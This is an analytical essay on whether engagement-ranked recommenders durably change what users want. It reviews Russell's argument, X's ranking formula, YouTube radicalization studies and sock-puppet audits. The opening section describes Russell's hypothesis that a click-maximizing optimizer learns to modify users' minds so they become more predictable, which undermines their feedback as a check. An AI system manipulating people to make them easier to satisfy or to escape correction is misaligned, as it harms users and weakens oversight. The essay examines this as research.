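# Whether recommender algorithms durably change what users want

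## The claim, and what would count as a lasting change in what users want

A recommender selects and orders items for each user, such as posts, videos, songs, films or products. Amazon put the first widely known large one online in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and social media companies adopted them only in the 2010s, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Most social media recommenders predict engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, shares and return visits. The usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

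Recommenders affect what people look at. The dispute is over whether they also change what people want, so that someone who spends a year with an engagement-ranked feed comes to want different things and still wants them after the feed is gone.

### Russell's argument and the doubts about it

The best-known argument that recommender algorithms durably change what users want comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The forum user zdgroff (2021) reproduced the key passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* Russell considers an algorithm that maximizes click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. He argues that it does better by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by finding things they like, because predictable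 users click more reliably on what the system picks. He says people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm gains by moving people towards the extremes. In his account, it learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences.

Russell repeated the claim to the US Senate in July 2023. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he based it on "theoretical analysis and simulations", citing a paper he had co-written, and on the common-sense point that extreme users are easier to predict. He added that the platforms' secrecy made large experiments to test it impossible. However, researchers working with Meta had run large experiments on feeds during the 2020 US election, and they published the first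 results that same summer. That December, in the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), he used recommenders as an early example of what he calls the King Midas problem, in which a system pursues a badly specified, fixed objective. This is why people with little interest in social media care about the answer. Clicks are feedback that can correct a system. If a very simple optimizer can change what the people giving that feedback want, their responses are no longer much of a check on it.

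zdgroff posted the question in April 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The post accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes, and doubts that today's systems do. Changing human behaviour is hard. Whatever an algorithm gained by making someone more predictable would probably disappear into noise, or look tiny beside the gain from simply showing that person what they already like to click on.

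A commenter, reallyeli, then offered a simpler explanation of the same facts. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them. They may well become more radical as a result and click on more of it, but in this explanation the added radicalism plays no part in why training favoured the algorithm. To distinguish the two explanations, reallyeli asked whether training would still pick a model that serves extreme content if that content did not make people's views more predictable, and guessed that it would, because such content gets clicks straight away.

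The thread contained little evidence for Russell's version. One reply cited a Facebook paper on using reinforcement learning (training by reward, which can count later results as well as immediate ones) to decide when to send notifications. Another, by Ozzie Gooen, cited anecdotes about people whom cable news had transformed. A third argued that if preferences are malleable and if algorithms can detect this, the pressure to exploit it is strong. That conditional seems right, but it doesn't answer zdgroff's objection, which was about the size of the effect.

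Both stories are compatible with feeds full of extreme content and with users who grow more extreme. They differ over why this happens, which is a question about incentives and formal models. A more basic empirical question is whether users change at all and, if they do, whether the change lasts. How recommender algorithms work helps explain why that is hard to answer.

### How an engagement-ranked feed works

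X is a convenient example because it published the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and updated it in May. Other platforms differ in detail, but the Knight First Amendment Institute essay finds the similarities much larger than the differences. The steps are roughly these:

1. The system collects candidates. Scoring every post for every user would take far too long, so a fast and crude step cuts the pool to a few hundred. According to X (2026), its candidates come from the accounts a person follows and from a similarity search over everyone else's posts.
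2. A model predicts responses. For each candidate it estimates the probability of each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, blocking the author and reporting. The underlying question is how people similar to this user responded to posts similar to this one.
3. The system adds the predictions up into a score, *Σ (weight × probability of action)*. Likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.
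4. It sorts the candidates by score, with some adjustments, such as marking down an author who has already appeared several times.
5. The user responds or scrolls past. Those responses join the user's history, which goes into the next round of predictions, and engineers use the accumulated records to retrain the model.

The weights a recommender gives to likes, retweets and replies strongly affect its ranking. When Twitter (now X) released an earlier version of its code in 2023, one file seemed to show that a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* Two imaginary posts, scored on these three terms alone, show the effect. A friend's holiday photo has a 5% chance of a like, 1% of a retweet and 0.1% of a reply, for a score of 0.025 + 0.010 + 0.027 = 0.062. A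 jibe at a politician has a 1% chance of a like, 0.2% of a retweet and 1% of a reply, for a score of 0.005 + 0.002 + 0.270 = 0.277. The jibe scores more than four times as high, although the user is five times as likely to "like" the photo. This ranking follows from the weights, without any change in the user's preferences.

The choice of signals matters too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the fact that the 2023 formula apparently didn't predict whether users would linger on a post, because optimizing for lingering promotes trashy content that people can't help staring at. X's 2026 list includes lingering.

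Engagement is a proxy, a measured quantity that the system optimizes in place of what its designers or users value. Companies care about revenue and about people coming back, but they have no good way to connect a single choice of post to either, while they learn within seconds whether somebody clicked. They also know the proxy is imperfect. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, got many misleading thumbnails, and switched to expected watch time.

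The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the system recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. It attributes these low rates to people not being very predictable. That counts somewhat against Russell's argument that years of optimization have made them predictable, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a rise from 0.8% to 0.9% could be worth a great deal to a platform and outsiders would be unlikely to notice it.

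### What a feed might change

"Changing users" covers several quite different things, and studies of recommenders measure different ones.

| What changes | Example | Is it a change in what the user wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | More running videos appear | No |
| Time spent | Half an hour more per day | Not by itself |
| Saved state | New follows, a longer watch history | No, but it outlasts the exposure and keeps altering the menu |
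| Beliefs | Thinks that crime is rising | Disputed |
| Political attitudes | Feels colder towards the other party | Partly, since beliefs and values mix |
| Habits | Opens the app on waking | Only if she would also choose it on reflection, or has come to like it |
| Tastes | Enjoys a genre that used to bore her | Yes |
| Wants endorsed on reflection | Now hopes to become a serious runner | Yes |

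An increase in time spent, though often cited, doesn't by itself show that users' wants have changed. It can come purely from attention capture, meaning that a feed gets more time or clicks by serving wants the user already has, just as a better bakery can sell more cake without changing anyone's tastes.

A durable preference change is a change in what a person would choose, given the same options and the same information, that lasts after the exposure that caused it ends. Requiring the same options rules out differences in choice that come from exposure or saved state. The contentious part of the definition is requiring the same information, which rules out differences that come from beliefs.

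Much of what looks like a new want is an old want combined with a new belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she loses the preference but still wants healthy teeth just as much. Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model formalizes this. In the model, *u* is the value a person puts on each complete way the world could be, and *U(X)* is the average of *u* over the worlds in which *X* is true, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. When she learns that *A* is true, her new valuation of *X* is *U_A(X) = U(A and X)*. Her ranking of toothpastes can therefore reverse without any change in *u*.

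The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took this idea very far, also in 1977, arguing that stable preferences could account for addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing, once one allows for changes in information, prices and income. If they were right in every case, no recommender, school or religion could change what anybody wants. According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that belief-based models can explain this much, since they work only under strong constraints, and ideas such as refining one's taste make little sense without real changes in preference. *A model of non-informational preference change* represents such changes formally. It treats each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which motivate the person, and lets the set of motivating dimensions change. On that model, a feed could change someone's wants without teaching her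 anything. For example, a reader who used not to care how sharply a post insults the other side could come to care about it.

Preferences are especially hard to separate from beliefs in politics. When zdgroff wondered whether the media change preferences or merely supply (mis)information, Gooen asked which one a disagreement about abortion would be, and the answer isn't obvious. The distinction still seems worth keeping where one can draw it, because a correction that may undo a false belief won't change a taste.

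People also have preferences about their own preferences, which Ashton and Franklin (2022) discuss as meta-preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film but wish she didn't. A recommender can also cause a shift that the user welcomes, such as by leading her to a kind of music she is glad to have found. Ashton and Franklin argue that causal analysis can't separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, and that one has to learn what the user thinks of the change.

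Clicks are a poor guide to what users want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm selected for them. A study described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, then compared their "For You" feeds with their feeds of followed accounts. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts that fitted them. Both findings concern a gap between what people click on and what they say they care about. That gap can exist on a person's first day, so neither finding requires that anyone changed. The gap does weaken the usual defence of recommenders, which is that they estimate people's preferences and then satisfy them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It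 or Not*, argue that recommenders lack a coherent normative foundation altogether.

### Three users with the same click log

Suppose that Ana, Bea and Chloe each clicked on 10 running videos a week in March and on 20 a week in June.

Ana's feed showed her more running videos, 100 a week in March and 200 in June, but she clicked on one in ten throughout. Bea had long wanted to lower her blood pressure, and in April she learned from a video that running helps. Chloe used to find running videos dull, but her taste changed and she now enjoys them for their own sake.

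The click log reads "10, then 20" for all three. The platform's record of what each user saw would show that Ana's click rate stayed flat, but this is of limited help because feeds don't pick running videos at random. If the system had merely become better at finding the ones Ana likes, her click rate would have risen too, even though she hadn't changed. The loop in step 5 also makes the cases harder to tell apart, because once Chloe starts clicking more, her feed shows her more running, so her menu changes as well.

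Bea and Chloe are even harder to tell apart, because they may click on exactly the same things. But they would behave differently under other conditions. If both were told that the blood pressure claim was false, Bea would lose interest and Chloe would keep watching.

### A test that could tell them apart

An experiment can distinguish the three. In the thread, zdgroff sketched the core of one, which is to expose one group to a recommender and not another, then put both in the same environment and see whether the exposed group has become more predictable. A slightly fuller version follows.

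Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, so that the groups start out alike on average. One group uses the recommender for some months while the other uses something else, such as a chronological feed. Everyone then gets the same conditions for a washout period, which helps separate lasting effects from momentary ones. Finally, both groups choose from the same menu, and the researchers compare their choices.

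If the recommender mostly produces people like Ana, the difference between the groups disappears as soon as the menus match. If it produces people like Bea, the difference lasts through the washout. zdgroff conceded that the design did not deal with information. Researchers can partly fix this: they can't make Bea forget the fact, but they can tell it to the other group before the final choice. That should remove any difference that comes only from the fact. If the recommender produces people like Chloe, a difference remains even after both groups have the fact. Google has used a similar design to study how people respond to ads over time.

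The final menu must not draw on anyone's follows or watch history, because data saved during the treatment would then shape the menu, and its effect could be mistaken for a lasting change in the person. The length of the washout is a compromise, because moods need time to pass but real, modest changes may fade in that time. Testing Russell's claim in particular also requires showing that the exposed group's choices are easier to predict, not just different. One could check this by running the same prediction method on both groups and comparing its accuracy. Even a positive result would leave open why the system had this effect. In the thread, reallyeli raised this objection and proposed watching which item an algorithm offers when it can choose between one that many people will click on and one that fewer will click on but that polarizes those who do.

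The comparison group also shows what people would have come to want without the recommender, which a before-and-after comparison can't. Tastes change with age, friends and the news. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the way users would shift without interference from the system could serve as a "safe" baseline for judging a recommender, and it estimates such shifts in simulation. Nobody can observe this baseline for a real person who uses the recommender, because that person can't live through the same period again without it, but a randomized comparison group gives its average. If interest in running rises from 50 to 58 on a 100-point scale among people with the recommender, and from 50 to 56 among people without it, the recommender accounts for 2 of the 8 points.

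Even this baseline depends on what the comparison group received. A trial that compares an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one estimates the effect of the ranking, but it can't show what either group would want if social media had never existed.

### Reading the numbers

Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviation (SD) units, which express an effect as a fraction of the typical spread between people. If interest in running has a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 2 points is 0.1 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that effect would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

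Any estimate from a sample also has some error. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. In a simple comparison of two groups of *n* people each, it extends about 1.96 × √(2/*n*) SD either side of the estimate, which is 0.09 SD with 1,000 people per group and 0.03 SD with 10,000.

Suppose two studies of those sizes both estimate an effect of 0.02 SD, with a confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.11 for the smaller study and about −0.01 to 0.05 for the larger one. Both are null results, meaning estimates not distinguishable from zero, but only the larger study rules out an effect of 0.1 SD, the full size of the effect in the running example. A null result rules out only effects larger than its confidence interval allows, and only for the outcome, length of exposure and comparison that the researchers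 chose. An experiment that changes people's feeds for six weeks can therefore give a fairly precise estimate of the effect of six weeks' exposure, but little evidence about the effect of ten years.

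## YouTube and the radicalization dispute

The most familiar accusation against a particular recommender is that YouTube's algorithm turned ordinary viewers into extremists. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made it in the New York Times in March 2018. She described how YouTube led viewers from videos of Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist rants, from videos of Hillary Clinton to left-wing conspiracy theories, and from videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons. She wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". The Wall Street Journal had reported a similar pattern a month earlier, and in 2019 the New York Times profiled Caleb Cain, who blamed YouTube for his own radicalization.

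The accusation is that YouTube recommends more extreme videos than the one a person is watching, that people follow those recommendations, and that watching the videos changes what they believe or want. Researchers can test the first two claims with viewing records, but confirming them would not show that the videos change what people believe or want.

In 2019, YouTube announced changes to make its recommender promote fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules. The company later claimed that watch time from recommendations of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation had fallen by 50%, and that watch time from "nonsubscribed" recommendations had fallen by 70%. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) notes that nobody had independently checked these figures against records of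 people's behaviour. The figures also leave out people who reach the same videos through a search or an outside link, and they measure viewing rather than opinions. If the 50% figure is right, though, the old recommender led to about twice as much viewing of these videos as the new one.

### Commenters who turned up on more extreme channels

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, examined whether people progressed from milder to more extreme channels. They sorted channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" were academics and podcast hosts who discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The "Alt-lite" denied being white supremacist but flirted with white supremacist ideas, and the "Alt-right" openly promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate. For comparison, they added media channels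 such as Vox, GQ and Wired. The full sample had 349 channels with more than 72 million comments.

"Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube" tracked commenters because it had no viewing histories. One group had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos in 2017. About 620,000 of these people were still commenting in 2018, and 12% of them commented on at least one Alt-right video that year, compared with 3.6% of people who had started on the media channels. Most of those who commented on Alt-right channels did so only once or twice. Their comments were probably friendly, since the researchers read 900 comments from the three political groups and found only five that criticized the video.

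These figures show an overlap between audiences that grew over time, but they aren't good evidence of a one-way pipeline. The researchers also ran the same analysis in the opposite direction. Of the people who started on Alt-right channels in 2017 and were still commenting a year later, 45% commented on Alt-lite videos and 54% on the media channels. Those rates are higher partly because the other groups are much bigger, and a "migration rate" depends heavily on the size of the destination. The rate also doesn't distinguish people who add an Alt-right channel to the variety of channels they already watch from people who abandon everything else for it.

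The comments don't show what YouTube recommended either. To examine that, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected unpersonalized recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who followed them at random. The simulated viewer who started from an Alt-lite channel and followed five channel recommendations came across an Alt-right channel about 1 time in 25. With video recommendations, it was about 1 time in 2,000. YouTube was already changing the system by then, so the simulation can't show what the commenters of 2016 or 2017 saw. The researchers call their results strong evidence that radicalization pathways exist, but say their work offers little insight into why.

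The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips proposed looking at supply and demand instead. They suggested that an audience for far-right video may have existed before there was much for it to watch, and that YouTube made such videos easy to publish and find. Counts from Horta Ribeiro and colleagues are compatible with this. The Alt-right channels they studied posted 958 videos in 2015 and 5,843 in 2018, while total views rose from 17 million to 106 million. That is about 18,000 views per video in both years, although the average was nearer 31,000 in 2017. Much of the growth in views therefore came from the increase in videos. But creators may have posted more because demand was rising, and the recommender may have caused that rise.

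### Records of what people watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used better data. Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, supplied the desktop browsing histories of 309,813 Americans who used YouTube between January 2016 and December 2019, so most of the records predate YouTube's changes. The researchers labelled 974 political channels and grouped people by the kind of political video they mostly watched.

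About 0.05% of users mostly watched far-right channels, and this group shrank slightly after a peak in late 2016. But far-right videos' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%, which suggests that a small audience was watching more. The audience for "anti-woke" channels, which the researchers define by their opposition to progressive social justice movements, grew quickly. These channels' share of viewing time rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 1.02% in 2019. People who left this group were more likely to move to left, centre or ordinary right-wing channels than to far-right ones, so it does not seem to be a major gateway to the far right.

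If recommendations lead people step by step towards extremes, far-right videos should become more common as a viewing session goes on. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no such increase in sessions of 20 or more videos, where far-right videos appeared slightly more often near the start. This is good evidence against radicalization in a single evening, but much weaker evidence against a process that takes months. The finding also covers only a minority of sessions, since 80% consisted of a single video.

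The researchers also looked at which page people had visited just before each far-right video. In 36% of cases it was another YouTube video, in 41% an outside website and in 8% the YouTube homepage. The researchers count the homepage among the alternatives to recommendation, which seems too generous to the recommender, since it also fills the homepage. Adding the homepage brings the share that recommendations could plausibly explain to about 44%. But the equivalent share for mainstream left-leaning videos is 51%, so far-right videos didn't depend unusually heavily on the recommender. The researchers acknowledge that some of the visits from outside sites may have been recommendations that people followed in another browser tab.

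Much of the paper's sceptical conclusion rests on what people did outside YouTube. Members of the far-right group were three times as likely as the average YouTube user to read far-right websites, and the authors take this as a sign that people bring their preferences to YouTube. That is plausible, but a durable preference change would produce the same correlation, since somebody who had acquired a taste for far-right material on YouTube would presumably look for it on other sites too. To distinguish the two explanations, one would need to know whether people started reading far-right websites before or after they started watching far-right videos on YouTube.

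One of their analyses follows people over time, comparing those who watched several videos of one kind in a single session with similar people who never watched more than one such video at a sitting. After a burst of four far-right videos, people's daily far-right viewing rose by about 31 seconds more than in the comparison group. Bursts of every other kind of political video also predicted more viewing of the same kind, with the largest increases for anti-woke videos. The researchers warn against reading this as cause and effect, because someone whose interest is already growing will binge now and watch more later.

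### Who gets recommended extremist videos

Hosseinmardi and colleagues had data on what people watched but not on what YouTube recommended to them. Chen and colleagues recorded both, using a browser extension that logged the activity of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020. The sample included extra participants who had expressed high levels of racial or gender resentment or who used YouTube heavily. The researchers distinguished "extremist" channels from "alternative" ones, which correspond roughly to the anti-woke group above.

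About 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 15% watched one from an alternative channel. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Most views came from people who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type (85% for extremist channels and 93% for alternative channels). Around half of the views came through pages outside YouTube, but so did 41% of views of ordinary channels.

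Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit holes", adding one condition at a time.

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It led to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

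Whether 3% is small depends on the concern. The figure covers only a few months, and 3% of a very large audience is a lot of people, but following one such recommendation is far from becoming an extremist. The definition also excludes anyone whom recommendations had already won over. If someone follows two recommendations to an extremist channel and then subscribes, nothing they watch there afterwards can count. The paper presents its figures as lower bounds for reasons like this.

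The recommender served people more of what they were already watching. When a participant had an extremist video open, 41% of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist videos, while such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news or non-political videos. This looks like attention capture, although it could still help strengthen a preference people already had.

Attitudes recorded in a late 2018 survey, especially hostile sexism, predicted who would watch alternative channels about two years later. The study's statistical model estimates that a person with the lowest hostile sexism score spends 0.4 minutes a week on these channels and a person with the highest score spends 383 minutes, with a very wide margin of error. The resentment therefore came before the viewing that the study recorded. It may not have come before these people started using YouTube, since many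 of them could have been watching similar videos for years by 2018, and the authors draw no causal conclusion.

Other researchers seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, covers seven studies of extremist material, six of which implicated the recommender. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because these studies test whether recommendations offer a path to extremist videos, which can exist even if few people take it. Haroon and colleagues, for example, used automated accounts that always followed the next recommendation, and acknowledge in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* that they have no data on what real users click.

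### Experiments on a copy of YouTube

None of the viewing studies assigned people to a recommender at random, so none could separate what people brought to YouTube from what they picked up there. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, got around this by building a website that looked and worked like YouTube, with real videos and recommendations that they could alter. They recruited 8,883 people in the United States across four experiments.

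In the first three experiments, participants took a survey, came back about a week later and watched an opening video on gun control or the minimum wage. They then chose the next video from a menu of four, up to four times. Some got balanced menus, with two videos from each side, while others got slanted menus, with three of the four videos on the same side as the one they had just watched. Participants could skip ahead after 30 seconds. They watched for 23 minutes on average, then took another survey.

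The slanted menus changed what people watched. They raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. They also changed how long some moderates watched. With a slanted menu, moderates who started with a liberal video in the third experiment watched for 7.3 minutes longer, and those who started with a conservative video in the first experiment watched for 4.9 minutes less.

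Slanted menus hardly changed people's opinions about the policy. The researchers averaged each person's answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and in most comparisons the slanted menu had no detectable effect on it. Both exceptions came from the third experiment, where slanted menus raised the index by 0.03 for conservatives and by 0.05 for moderates who had started with a conservative video. The menus had no consistent effects on trust in the media or on affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other.

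Liu and colleagues calculated that these experiments had an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result for true effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on the policy index. Smaller effects could easily have gone unnoticed. If every question had five possible answers, one step would be worth 0.25. If 16% of people then moved one step on every question, the average would change by 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04.

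The treatment also changed viewing only slightly. A difference of 6 to 12 percentage points over at most four choices amounts to no more than about a quarter to a half of one video. Half a video on the minimum wage is unlikely to change many people's minds, so the lack of an effect on opinions is partly due to how little the viewing differed.

The researchers have two answers to this. First, their surveys did detect persuasion when the treatment was larger. Moderates with slanted menus who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. Second, their fourth experiment took away the choice of videos. It assigned 1,032 people to fixed sequences about the minimum wage that either stayed at the same level of extremity or became steadily more extreme. The escalating sequences had no detectable effect beyond that of the constant ones.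 This is a more direct test of Tufekci's claim, although it is limited by its sample size and by its subject, which rarely leads people to terrorism. The researchers avoided subjects such as white nationalism for ethical reasons.

They also analysed transcripts of the videos they had collected to check whether real YouTube recommendations escalate. They found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. Like many audits, this one used recommendations that didn't depend on a viewer's history.

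*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier draft covering the first three experiments. It discloses an unrestricted research grant from Meta, which has an obvious interest in such results. The team registered its plans in advance and published its data and code, so others can check the analysis.

### Pushing YouTube's own recommender towards news

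Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, ran a longer experiment on YouTube itself. They recruited 2,142 frequent users to install a browser extension for four weeks, and analysed the 1,188 who stayed active enough. In the first week, the extension only recorded behaviour. For the next two weeks, it played a news video in the background every ten minutes for one randomly chosen group, and YouTube's recommender responded as though these users had watched the videos. Another group saw banners about the benefits of following the news, and a control group saw YouTube as usual.

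The background videos raised news from 8% to 16% of what YouTube recommended to that group, and from 4.5% to 19% of what the group watched. The control group's news viewing stayed at around 4%. The banners, which told people why they should choose differently, had no detectable effect.

The recommender didn't fully determine what people watched, though. Before the intervention, the political videos YouTube recommended to conservatives had an average slant of 0.25, on a scale where 0 is neutral and positive numbers are right-leaning. The videos they chose averaged 0.56.

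The extension stopped playing news after the third week but kept recording. News viewing fell to 9% in the fourth week, still about twice the original level. The fourth week wasn't a proper washout period, because the background videos remained in people's watch histories and 19% of YouTube's recommendations were still for news, so the higher viewing may not reflect even a small durable change in what people wanted. Ana, whose clicks on running videos rose only because her menu changed, would have shown the same pattern. If anything, the sharp fall in viewing while recommendations stayed high suggests that people hadn't developed much of an appetite for news, although for most of them that week fell over Christmas or New Year.

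In a survey at the end of the third week, Yu and colleagues found no relation between the extra news people watched and their political participation, the accuracy of their beliefs, their polarization or their support for democratic norms. This null result is less informative than the result for viewing. The researchers related each person's answers to how much news that person had watched instead of comparing the randomly assigned groups, so differences between keen and reluctant news viewers could distort the estimate. The treatment also consisted of reliable news from a balanced set of outlets, not the kind of material that worried YouTube's critics.

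### How far the sceptical conclusion goes

The evidence makes it unlikely that YouTube was turning ordinary viewers into extremists on a large scale in 2020 or later. YouTube rarely recommended extremist content to people who hadn't sought out similar channels, and showing people more slanted recommendations had little immediate effect on their opinions. Critics can still argue that researchers studied the platform too late, followed viewers for too short a time, or relied on averages that hid effects on the most susceptible viewers.

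The first objection has some force, since Chen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues all collected their data after the 2019 changes. An earlier version of the recommender might have radicalized people, and might even have made later studies look more reassuring, because those people would appear in 2020 as loyal subscribers with strong prior views. Sceptics can reply that browsing records from 2016 to 2019 contain no sign of escalation within sessions or of a growing far-right group, and that Liu and colleagues deliberately made their menus more slanted than YouTube's own so that the result wouldn't depend on how the recommender worked at the time. These are reasonable replies, but nobody has a record from before 2019 of both what YouTube recommended to a large sample of people and what those people believed. YouTube's own logs could supply only the recommendations.

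The length of exposure matters more for the question of lasting change. Suppose each weekly session moves a person by 0.01 on the 0-to-1 index, which would usually be too little for Liu and colleagues to detect, and a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives each week. Over many weeks, the total approaches *0.01 / (1 − r)*. If half the shift fades each week, the total never exceeds 0.02. If only 5% fades, it approaches 0.2, a substantial change in someone's politics. The same result after 23 minutes could therefore precede very different results after two years, depending on how quickly the effect fades, which none of these studies measured.

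Liu and colleagues reply that 23 minutes is long by the standards of persuasion research. In the comparable experiments they reviewed from one leading journal, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and many such experiments do find effects. If YouTube's recommendations were as powerful as popular accounts claim, their study should have detected some effect. This is a good argument against a strong effect but a poor one against a weak effect that builds up, and they say they can't rule out effects of exposure over months or years.

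Averages can also obscure large changes in a small share of viewers. If a slanted recommender moved 1% of its viewers halfway across the index and left everyone else unchanged, the average effect would be 0.005, a quarter of the smallest effect that the experiments could reliably detect. Even if it moved that 1% from one end to the other, the average would be only 0.01. A study like this therefore can't reliably detect radicalization confined to one viewer in a hundred, which could mean more than 20 million people among YouTube's more than two billion users.

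Liu and colleagues did look for groups that responded more strongly, dividing people by age, education, political interest and YouTube use, and found none. Sceptics also reply that the heavy viewers of extremist channels seem to have been unusual to begin with, as the 2018 survey answers indicate. But researchers know least about these viewers. In a sample of 1,181 people, the 0.6% who did most of the extremist viewing amount to about seven people, too few to show whether they already wanted such videos or YouTube helped make them want more.

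## What automated test accounts can and cannot show about users

Heavy viewers of extremist videos are too rare to appear in most surveys, but researchers can create any number of automated accounts that imitate them. In a sock-puppet audit, automated accounts follow scripts to use a platform as people would, and researchers record what its recommender shows them. An audit can show what the recommender would offer someone who behaved in a particular way, but not whether it would change that person's opinions or tastes, because the accounts have none.

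### How researchers build an audit

Most audits follow roughly the same steps. Haroon and colleagues ran about 100,000 accounts for one such audit, *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*.

1. Create the accounts. Each one gets its own browser, and researchers try to hold constant anything else that the platform might react to, such as location or language. According to an earlier version of the paper, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), these accounts didn't log in to Google, because registering so many was infeasible and YouTube can personalize through cookies anyway.
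2. Train them on a viewing history. Each account watched 100 political videos from one of five categories, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds each. To categorize a video, the researchers took the Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many prominent left-wing accounts (*L*) and right-wing accounts (*R*) they followed. The video's slant is *(R − L) / (R + L)*. If *R* is 30 and *L* is 10, the slant is 0.5, which counts as "right". "Very right" starts at 0.6.
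3. Fix a rule for choosing the next item. These accounts started from a random video and then played the top "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row, as YouTube's autoplay would.
4. Record the recommendations, both on the homepage and at each step of the trail.
5. Compare them with what a control account receives. Here, the accounts trained on centrist videos served as the baseline. Two accounts that behave identically will still see somewhat different things, so Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, also ran identical pairs to measure this noise.

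### What YouTube offered the accounts

YouTube mostly recommended videos to partisan accounts from their own side. The first video on the homepage came from the account's own category 58% of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5% for very-right ones. Across the eight videos visible without scrolling, these figures fell to 34% and 48%. Right-leaning videos still made up 16% of the first recommendations to very-left accounts.

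There was much less sign of escalation. Very-right accounts got 37% more very-right videos at the twentieth step than at the random starting point, but the share was highest at the first recommendation, so it didn't climb steadily. The average slant of the very-right videos they saw barely moved, from 0.77 to 0.79. Haroon and colleagues had concluded in the 2022 version of the paper that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content", but in the published version they report no meaningful increase in extremity.

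The share of recommendations from channels classified in published lists as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic did rise, from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of accounts received at least one such recommendation. The 36% figure is about what one should expect from such low rates over many steps. If 2% of recommendations at each of 20 steps came from these channels, independently, then 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% of accounts would receive at least one. The lists are broad, and include socialists and religious conservatives along with QAnon and white identitarian channels.

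Researchers can also use test accounts to check whether a viewer can get out of a filter bubble. In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) had accounts watch 40 videos that promoted misinformation on a topic such as 9/11 or vaccines, then 40 that debunked it. They scored each set of recommendations by counting every promoting video as 1, every debunking video as −1 and the rest as 0, and taking the average. Ten recommendations with four promoting videos and one debunking video would score 0.3.

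Watching the debunking videos generally improved the scores, though the effect varied by topic, and in some cases no real bubble had formed beforehand. Tomlein and colleagues also compared their March 2021 results with those of a similar audit from mid-2019 and found more misinformation about vaccines and less about the moon landing, a poor result given YouTube's promises of reform.

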